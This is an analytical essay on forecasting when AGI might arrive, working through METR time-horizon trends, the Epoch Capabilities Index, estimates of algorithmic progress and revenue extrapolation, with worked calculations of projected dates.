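Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts and the GATE model all depend on a guess about how much computation AGI needs. Other forecasters avoid that guess by measuring what AI systems can already do, fitting a line to the scores and extending it to a level of ability that they think would be enough. Davidson had recommended this approach for any field where progress can be measured.

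### How a time horizon becomes a date

METR introduced the most influential of these measures in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the January 2026 version, which METR (2026) calls Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 of them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times to get each task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

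chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human working time, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which (t ÷ h)^β equals 1/4. In the original paper, 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which makes β about 0.86.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so an AI with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two and a quarter hours. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of similar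 length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the date follows from:

date = date of measurement + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The target is a matter of judgement. For the Automated Coder milestone, Kokotajlo chose an 80% horizon of one year of human work. He had previously required three years, but lowered the target after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A working year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from the three-hour horizon that 80,000 Hours reported for September 2026, with a doubling time of four months:

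log₂(2,000 ÷ 3) ≈ 9.4 doublings; 9.4 × 4 months ≈ 38 months, or late 2029

The same calculation with other inputs gives:

| Target horizon at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | August 2028 | Early 2030 |
| One year | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Three years | May 2030 | Early 2033 |

Kokotajlo's lower target brings the date forward by only six months at the faster rate. He has wondered whether AI would need a horizon of a month or a hundred years, but even a hundred years would move the date only from late 2029 to early 2032. The growth rate matters more, and it is the input that a new method can change.

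### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on a single set of tasks. Epoch AI combines the scores of many models on many benchmarks, estimating how difficult each benchmark is and how able each model is, much as an examiner might compare students who took different tests. The scale is arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. No score corresponds to AGI, so forecasters often convert the index into time horizons. The technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points double the 80% horizon. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would mean a doubling every 4.3 months:

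12 months × 5 ÷ 14 ≈ 4.3 months

This is close to the four months in the example, but it is weak confirmation. The rule comes from models that METR had also tested, and AI companies train their models for the kinds of tasks in both measures.

### Reasoning models as a test

If spending or computing power grows more slowly, benchmark scores could fall below the trend. Extending the trend also assumes that new methods will arrive as often, and raise scores as much, as they did during the period used to fit it. The choice of period therefore determines which past advances count as normal.

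The arrival of reasoning models in autumn 2024 tests the assumption. Suppose a forecaster had started with GPT-4, which had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and used the long-run doubling time of seven months. The forecast for Claude Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, would have been:

3.5 minutes × 2^(32 ÷ 7) ≈ 83 minutes

METR measured 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. On the old trend, AI would not have reached that level until January 2027. Both measurements are uncertain, but even starting from the top of METR's range for GPT-4, the old trend gives a forecast of 164 minutes, which is below the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.5 (170 minutes).

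The doubling time becomes shorter as older models drop out of the calculation:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the difference between the columns arises because the tasks changed. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line steeper without any change in the models. METR considers the new set better, but thinks it probably measures a slightly different trend. The original tasks also show an acceleration, so the change of tasks can't explain all of the difference.

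Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index also began to rise faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. That was five months before the first reasoning models came out, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizons became 40% faster in October 2024.

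A later analysis fitted separate lines to the scores of reasoning models and earlier models. In September 2024 the reasoning line was about five points above the older line, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the old pace. Since then, the steeper slope of the reasoning line, 14 points a year instead of 6, has mattered more. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, a score the old line would not reach until about spring 2029.

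In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested whether this description was better than the alternatives. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test. Separate lines for the two types of model did best on the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate.

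The fourth series, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained models much for this setup. Epoch AI had only a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. Still, this result suggests that reasoning models may have sped up AI progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, more than AI progress in general.

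### A new slope, a one-off gain or a curve

The simplest interpretation is that the faster growth will last. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend.

The main alternative explanation is that companies got a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In 2024 reinforcement learning took up a small share of training computation, so a company could increase it tenfold without a much larger budget. Once it takes up most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Kokotajlo favored this explanation in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post and expected that growth would fall back toward its long-run average.

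In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt noted that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 135 days that year. But he thought the data could also reflect a single jump when OpenAI released its o3 model in April, followed by nearly normal growth. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

A temporary boost would still bring AGI closer. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculated that two years of doubling every 3.5 months, followed by a return to doubling every seven months, would leave horizons about ten times longer than without the boost, a permanent gain of about two years. The post also argued that companies got this boost without raising their spending on computation any faster than before, so progress may depend less on computation than forecasters had thought.

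There has been little sign of the slowdown so far. 80,000 Hours still gave a four-month doubling time in September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on Epoch AI's reasoning line in June. By mid-August no newer public model had beaten it, which left the best score two points below the line, but gaps of that size are common. The trend could also look steady because a new boost is replacing one that is fading. For instance, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to AI-assisted research.

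It is also possible that growth was faster than exponential all along. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the trend must eventually shoot upward. One way to represent this is to make each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the one-year target is about 25 months away:

4 × (1 − 0.9^9.4) ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ 25 months, or October 2028

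All later doublings, however many, would happen before early 2030. The 10% is only an illustration, but the choice of curve had a large effect on Kokotajlo's forecast. In December 2025, replacing his faster-than-exponential curve with an exponential one pushed the forecast date for the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034. Using a four-month doubling time with the exponential curve moved it up to 2030.

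METR found in its 2025 paper that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a definite date. This counts against a strong upward bend before March 2025, but not against one that starts later. Kokotajlo prefers the faster curve on theoretical grounds, but he doubted that the recent acceleration was evidence for it, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up at the same time and the argument about infinite horizons does not apply to them.

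Greenblatt expects the bend to come later than Kokotajlo does. He thinks people use much the same skills for a project of a few months as for one of several years, while a task of a day or a week requires less. If the same is true of AI, longer tasks should stop being harder only once horizons reach months. He gave a 10–15% chance that doublings would become twice as fast for this reason before AI can do one-month tasks at 80% reliability. By his account, Kokotajlo's figure was about 35%.

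### A yearly chance of a new slope

Kokotajlo's unused idea of a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope is easy to try. METR's data cover about seven years and contain one clear break, which suggests a chance of perhaps 15% a year. Suppose a break halves the doubling time. The chance that none occurs in the 38 months before the late-2029 date is:

0.85^(38 ÷ 12) ≈ 60%

The median therefore stays at late 2029, but the other 40% of the probability moves earlier. For example, a break after one year would bring the date forward to October 2028. The median alone doesn't show this effect of new paradigms.

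A single break in the trend is very little evidence for the 15% yearly chance of another, and the next break could slow progress if current methods stop producing gains. The baseline doubling time also has to come from a period without a break. The seven-month average already includes some of the effect of reasoning models, so adding a yearly chance of similar shifts to it would count that effect twice.

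### Tests that are running out of hard tasks

The measurements have become less precise as AI has improved, which makes it harder to choose among these interpretations. METR needs tasks that the best models fail, and it had few left by January 2026. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and estimated the others. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

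Technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at the fast rate.

Such ranges are too wide to show whether the one-off gain has ended. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes in August 2025. Nine months later, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, which implies a doubling about every four months. At Greenblatt's slower rate of one doubling every 170 days, the horizon would have been about 11 hours, well within the usual margin of error.

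The 80% horizons have more room to grow. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, makes this point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and objects to the 50% threshold because it indicates little about reliability. By the formula above, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of under five minutes at 99%. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% trend had already slowed after o3, even though the 50% trend had not.

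Harder tasks would not make the test more like ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the graph can't support conclusions about jobs because the tasks are too artificial and the group of people who set the human times is too small and unrepresentative. METR acknowledges much of the criticism that its tasks are artificial. They have clear instructions and automatic grading, mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and none involve working with anyone else. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is graded by automatic checks.

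### Naam's figures from inside the companies

In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* used company data to estimate the size of this difference. OpenAI had published monthly success rates for its AI on real research tasks of various lengths, and Google DeepMind had released similar data for a single period. The paper puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google DeepMind and 16 at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and unclear or impossible requests.

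Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 41 times longer than Google's and 33 times longer than OpenAI's, or about six and nine hours. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about current AI and its future growth.

Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. The real-world figures are about 20 and 11 times shorter than the three hours that 80,000 Hours gives for the best models. METR had also warned that its human times are too long for experienced staff, because its contractors start each task without background knowledge. Naam says researchers already expected a gap of up to tenfold for this reason, so the OpenAI figure is not very surprising.

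A constant gap would have a limited effect on the date. If real horizons are 33 times shorter but double just as often, they are five doublings behind, which is 20 months at the four-month rate. The delay would be smaller if the target shrank as well. An experienced engineer might need only a tenth as long as METR's contractors for the same job, in which case a year of work on METR's scale would be about five weeks inside a company.

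Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast from the AI Futures Project, would predict. If that continued for a few years, forecasts based on METR's trend would give dates that are much too early. But METR's trend implies only about one doubling in four months, so the comparison covers very little growth. The tasks may also have become harder, since researchers tend to give AI more difficult work as they see it improve. Success on one-hour jobs could then stay flat even if the AI had improved.

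METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons were very different. This partly addresses the concern, because it suggests that a benchmark can have the wrong level but roughly the right growth rate. However, those results also came from benchmarks, so they cannot rule out slower growth in real work. Naam credits METR with working on this problem, including in a report it published on the same day as his essay. A full year of company data on a fixed mix of tasks would be better evidence than any current comparison.

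### How long a shift takes to show

Even a good measurement reveals a change of trend late, as Epoch AI's current scores show for reasoning models. New leading models normally scored within about five points of the old trend line. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was four points above the line, so it looked like a good model on the old trend. In December, o1 was eight points above it, a clear sign that something had changed.

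A single high score could reflect either a one-off jump or a faster trend. If o1 had produced a one-off jump and progress had then returned to 6 points a year, the best score in August 2025 would have been about 147. GPT-5 scored 150, which is within the normal range. The first score clearly outside that range came in December 2025, fifteen months after the first reasoning models were released. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155, while the jump alone would have led to about 149.

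People outside the companies may have to wait longer, because the strongest models are often unreleased. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The scores of its internal models made that reading hard to defend.

A more dramatic shift would show up sooner, but forecasters also have less time to notice one than they did in 2024. A fifteen-month delay in noticing a shift hardly mattered to someone who expected AGI in 2047. In December 2026, fifteen months is more than two-fifths of the time left before the late-2029 date in the example.

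## Whether better methods arrive in large steps or small ones

A straight trend line can be the result of hundreds of small improvements or of a few big ones. Suppose better methods have made training three times as efficient each year on average. That could come from gains of 9.6% about once a month, or from one 81-fold leap about every four years. If the improvements arrive at random, the two cases give very different waits for the next 81-fold gain:

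| | Monthly gains of 9.6% | 81-fold leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 4 years | 2.8 years |
| Chance that it takes less than a year | Almost none | 22% |
| Chance that it takes more than five years | 5% | 29% |

If methods improve in small steps, a forecaster can extend the trend line and be wrong by only a few months, but predicting when the next large step will arrive is mostly luck.

### How researchers measure progress in methods

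Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually infer it from the improvement that growth in training computation doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists infer productivity growth from output that labor and capital don't explain.

Anson Ho and colleagues did this in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025. They combined the trend in their capability index with estimates of the computation behind each model, and found that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training computation each year. A simplified version of the calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose scores rise 14 points a year, computation grows 4.2-fold a year and each tenfold increase in computation is worth ten points:

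explained by computation: 10 × log₁₀ 4.2 ≈ 6.2 points

left for better methods: 14 − 6.2 = 7.8 points, or 10^0.78 ≈ 6-fold

This example assumes that a tenfold increase adds ten points. If it added only eight, the same scores would imply a 13-fold gain from methods.

A simpler approach is to track how much computation models use to reach a given capability level. With few models to compare, this can give absurd results. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the computation. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

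Epoch AI has collected the main estimates, including an earlier one by Ho and colleagues and one by the researcher Aaron Scher:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| The same, two other methods | 10-fold and 20-fold | 2 to 400 and 7 to 40 |
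| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

These mostly cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because companies publish little about the computation they use afterwards.

Estimates differ partly because they measure different things. One objection to the forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* was that its result depended on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers probably used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. When a more efficient model later matches one of these, progress looks rapid even if the best methods have barely changed.

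### Taking the modern language model apart

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy.

The researchers started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time: the activation function, the way the network keeps track of word order, the normalization that keeps its internal values stable, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from normalizing values before each step instead of after it, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. Because the gains overlapped, making four of the changes together gave only a 1.33-fold improvement, compared with the 3.55-fold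 improvement predicted by multiplying their separate results.

Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, so most of it had to come from somewhere else. Gundlach and colleagues next compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer, and fitted this curve to the best results:

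loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and an estimated 1.9 of it is beyond any model's power to remove. The rest falls in proportion to C^−α, where C is training computation and α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much computation therefore removes 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's, so the transformer's advantage grows as computation increases.

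The other method whose benefit depends on scale is a recipe. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional computation on larger models. A 2022 paper from DeepMind, known by the name of its Chinchilla model, showed that the amount of training data should grow just as fast. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this correction from published formulas. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for typical notable models in 2023, the gains are:

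| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | |

This works out at 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the 2024 paper. At 10^16 operations the total might be only 20-fold.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the experiments took three days on eight chips and the result for 2023 assumes that the fitted curves hold at roughly 100,000 times the computation. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations. The two large changes dominate in all these cases, but the total is very uncertain.

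The estimate for "everything else" may also be too low. It includes mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one later paper that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain increases with scale.

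### Buying progress with an old idea

Forethought gives the example of a method that makes training twice as efficient at 10^15 operations and 1,000 times as efficient at 10^25. If the benefit grows steadily in between, then:

gain = 2 × (C ÷ 10^15)^0.27

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by 1.86. Suppose researchers discover this method and then nothing else, while training computation grows 4.2-fold a year. Measured against the old method, efficiency still improves every year:

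4.2^0.27 ≈ 1.47

Measured algorithmic progress would be 47% a year even if researchers had stopped having new ideas. The trend would be smooth because spending grew smoothly, so a smooth trend is not good evidence that progress comes from many small discoveries.

The mistake matters when spending slows. If budgets stay flat and only better chips add computation, computation grows about 1.7-fold a year. A forecaster who treats the 47% as a separate trend expects effective compute to grow 1.7 × 1.47 = 2.5-fold a year, or about 98-fold in five years. But with computation growing more slowly, the old idea yields only a 1.7^0.27 ≈ 1.15-fold gain a year, so effective compute grows 1.96-fold a year, or 29-fold in five years. A forecast that adds computation and methods as separate terms on a log scale is too high because it assumes that gains that depended on rising spending will continue without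 it.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models whose efficiency improves 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Using the paper's earlier figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Even at the slower rate, most of the gain comes from the single switch to transformers.

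Scale also affects which ideas researchers find. A method that needs 10^24 operations to show its value will look useless in a small experiment, so a shortage of computation could delay its discovery as well as its use. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a bad implementation would beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold, and somebody would notice. More computation may therefore make the next large step more likely in any given year. Methods that only work at scales nobody has reached could also make future progress faster than we would expect from the historical record.

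### Data, tuning and what efficiency leaves out

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from a different kind of system, thinks that "algorithmic progress" lumps together things with very different prospects. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the progress of large language models into five parts:

- Improvements to the core learning method. Apart from the transformer itself, he thinks these have added less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
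- Techniques that let models handle long texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.
- Tuning for particular chips and model sizes. This takes constant work but has a ceiling, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.
- Better data, including material from paid experts and text written by stronger models.
- New abilities that are not gains in efficiency, such as reasoning at length and working with images.

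He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matched the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold drop. His rough breakdown is:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core method) × 2.5 (tuning) × 8 (data) = 600

Byrnes also warns about double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, until its engineers get it back to 60%. The engineers may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outsider who had already counted the new chips at 60% would then count the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that this helps explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put algorithmic gains at about fourfold a year, although Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and Amodei knows far more about it.

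Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data directly by training small models with different combinations of published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 44, but the newest recipe and data together were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest, or 1.57-fold a year. As with the transformer's components, combining the separate gains overstates the total.

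Data improvements fit the picture of many small gains, because researchers can improve filtering a little at a time. But Patel and Han point out that careful selection probably matters less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text without much harm. Their datasets were also mostly selected from the same web crawl, and nobody can keep improving a selection from a fixed stock of text forever. AI-written text might remove that limit, but they did not test it.

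Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, thinks that better data and scale-dependent methods both matter, but doubts that either fully explains the estimates. A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet their designs don't look a million times different. But capabilities also improved in 2025 without much growth in training computation, which scale-dependent methods cannot explain.

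### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Other technologies offer a rough base rate for large steps. In 2020 AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, published an investigation of discontinuities in technological trends. The group measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. It found ten events that clearly amounted to more than 100 years of progress on some measure, including the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship launched in 1858. Another 53 events were smaller or less certain.

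The 63 jumps AI Impacts found show that discontinuities happen, but not how often to expect one, because AI Impacts was looking for them and its sample therefore contains too many technologies that jumped. An earlier study by Katja Grace compared progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes its conclusion that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over periods of years. Grace's sample is also biased, because it consists of fields with good measurements, which she thought probably improve faster than most.

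Counting in years also makes jumps look rare in a field that is already moving fast. At threefold a year, a 100-year discontinuity in AI methods would be a gain of 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth 77-fold at the scale of 2017. At the average rate in the 2024 paper, that is about four years of progress:

log 77 ÷ log 2.83 ≈ 4.2 years

The largest known step in language models, equal to four years of progress, would be far too small for AI Impacts' top ten. Still, some current forecasts put AGI less than four years away.

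### Gains without larger training runs

Evidence from inside the companies in late 2026 makes it harder to attribute recent progress to scale. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates of training computation have typically been too high. If those estimates also exaggerated how fast training computation grew, researchers have credited computation with gains that came from better methods.

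METR had reached a compatible conclusion in November after examining Anthropic's internal data. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the reason for the company's acceleration. An old method that improves with scale gives no extra benefit when the scale barely changes, so something new must have been responsible.

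Money could have paid for better methods. Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use it for experiments and for producing training data as well as for the final training run. The size of that run doesn't include these other costs.

Kaplan's data also show how much the pretraining experiments leave out. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, and o3's was almost the same, at 0.902. Their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, were 127, 142.5 and 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. By Gundlach and colleagues' measure, there was almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3. Most of the difference in their AECI scores came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, the same change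 that made benchmark trends steeper from 2024.

Pretraining progress has since sped up sharply too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log perplexity, a measure of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI credits mainly long-term investment in research and computation, and only partly automation, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The published curve can't show whether the acceleration came from one important idea, many small ones that arrived together, or a much larger training run.

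### What a forecaster can assume

As long as spending keeps growing, forecasters can reasonably extend the combined trend for a few years. The trend already includes the benefits of scale, better data and small refinements, so forecasters don't need to know how much each contributed.

A forecast that gives large steps their own hazard rate needs a slower baseline for other progress. Counting the transformer and reasoning models as the large steps since 2012 gives two in 14 years, or about a 35% chance of another within three years. Using the sixfold yearly gain as the baseline would probably count part of both steps twice. Without those steps, the yearly gain is much smaller: about 9% for the minor changes in Gundlach and colleagues' total, 30% in Byrnes's estimate, or 57% in Patel and Han's experiment, which includes better data. All three figures are probably too low for current systems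 because they leave out most of what happens after pretraining.

The choice of baseline also determines how much a funding slump would matter. Suppose again that AGI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. The years until AI reaches it would be:

| Yearly gain from methods | Computation grows 4.2-fold a year | Spending stays flat (1.7-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 1.57-fold | 4.9 | 9.4 |

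If better methods arrive regardless of funding, a slump adds about a year to the wait. If the sixfold rate depends on growing budgets and falls to 1.57-fold without them, the wait goes from 2.9 years to 9.4. Anthropic's recent gains suggest the shorter delay is more likely, because they did not need much larger training runs. But Anthropic's research budget was growing rapidly at the time, and nobody has yet seen how fast methods improve at a leading AI company when the money for experiments stops growing.

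## Revenue, spending and talent

Forecasters use AI revenue in two ways. Some treat it as a measure of how useful AI has become, and extend its growth until it rivals the world economy. Others treat it as a cause of progress, through the investment loop. In both cases, weak sales would point to a later date for AGI, either because AI may be less useful than the trend suggested or because companies may have less to spend on improving it.

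### Extending revenue to the size of the world economy

The AI Futures Project gave a simple version of the first method in December 2025. Frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold a year. World output is roughly $100 trillion, so:

log(100 trillion ÷ 20 billion) ÷ log 4.1 ≈ 6 years, or the end of 2031

If revenue took twice as long to double, it would grow about twofold a year, and the date would move to the end of 2037.

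Nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI. 80,000 Hours chose $10 trillion, just under a tenth of world output. White-collar workers earn more than that, about a quarter of world output, but customers would need time to put such a system to full use. These are the dates for both targets, starting from the $100 billion a year that frontier AI was earning in September 2026:

| Yearly growth | Reaches $10 trillion | Reaches $100 trillion |
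|---|---|---|
| 5.5-fold, the pace of 2026 up to September | Mid-2029 | Late 2030 |
| 3-fold, a little below the pace since 2022 | End of 2030 | Early 2033 |
| 1.73-fold, with revenue doubling half as often | Early 2035 | Spring 2039 |

At threefold annual growth, raising the target tenfold delays the date by only two years, while halving the growth rate delays it by at least four.

Recent revenue figures support both ends of the table. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a yearly rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. By the end of September the rate was close to $120 billion, almost four times what it was at the start of the year. Kokotajlo had said that fourfold growth over the whole of 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates. But most of the growth came in the first half of the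 year. Anthropic's revenue grew 88% in February and only 4% in September, according to the analyst Henry Blodget's calculation in *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026). At 4% a month, revenue would grow 1.6-fold in a year, which is slower than the bottom row of the table.

Customers may have used less AI over the summer. Anthropic earned 83% of its revenue in the first half of the year from usage rather than subscriptions, so sales fall quickly when usage does. A chip shortage may also have limited sales, because demand exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity.

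Other companies' histories suggest that such growth will fade. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* compared OpenAI with Google, Uber, Moderna and Cheniere Energy, whose revenue had all passed $10 billion unusually fast. Only Google later reached $100 billion. Yet forecasters who expected AI to follow this pattern have been too cautious so far, and so has at least one AI company. In November 2025, Anthropic projected revenue of up to $70 billion in 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Banks on Increased AI Demand for 28% Growth Jump*. By the third quarter of 2026, its annualized revenue was already $68 billion.

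Some critics call the argument circular, because revenue could reach $10 trillion only if AGI had already arrived. A reply in the forum discussion *Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously* is that only the definition of AGI is circular. Without the term "AGI", the claim is that Anthropic's AI would take over huge parts of the economy within a couple of years if revenue kept growing at the current rate. This answers the charge of circularity but gives no reason to expect the growth to continue. If AI stopped improving, it would eventually run out of new work to take on and revenue would level off, so the forecast still needs separate evidence that AI will keep improving.

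### Tying revenue to capability

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues addressed part of this problem by relating revenue to AI's capabilities instead of to the calendar. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so they assumed:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

The forecaster guesses what the leading company's revenue will be when its AI first qualifies as an Automated Coder. The formula converts that revenue into an ECI score, and the AI Futures Project's model estimates when AI will reach that score.

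Suppose the guess is $1 trillion a year, a figure invented for this example. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 14.7-fold from $68 billion:

15 × log₁₀ 14.7 ≈ 17.5 points

At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, that takes 14 months. If a chip shortage halved the pace, it would take 28 months. A forecaster who extrapolated revenue from its past trend alone would miss this delay until it affected sales.

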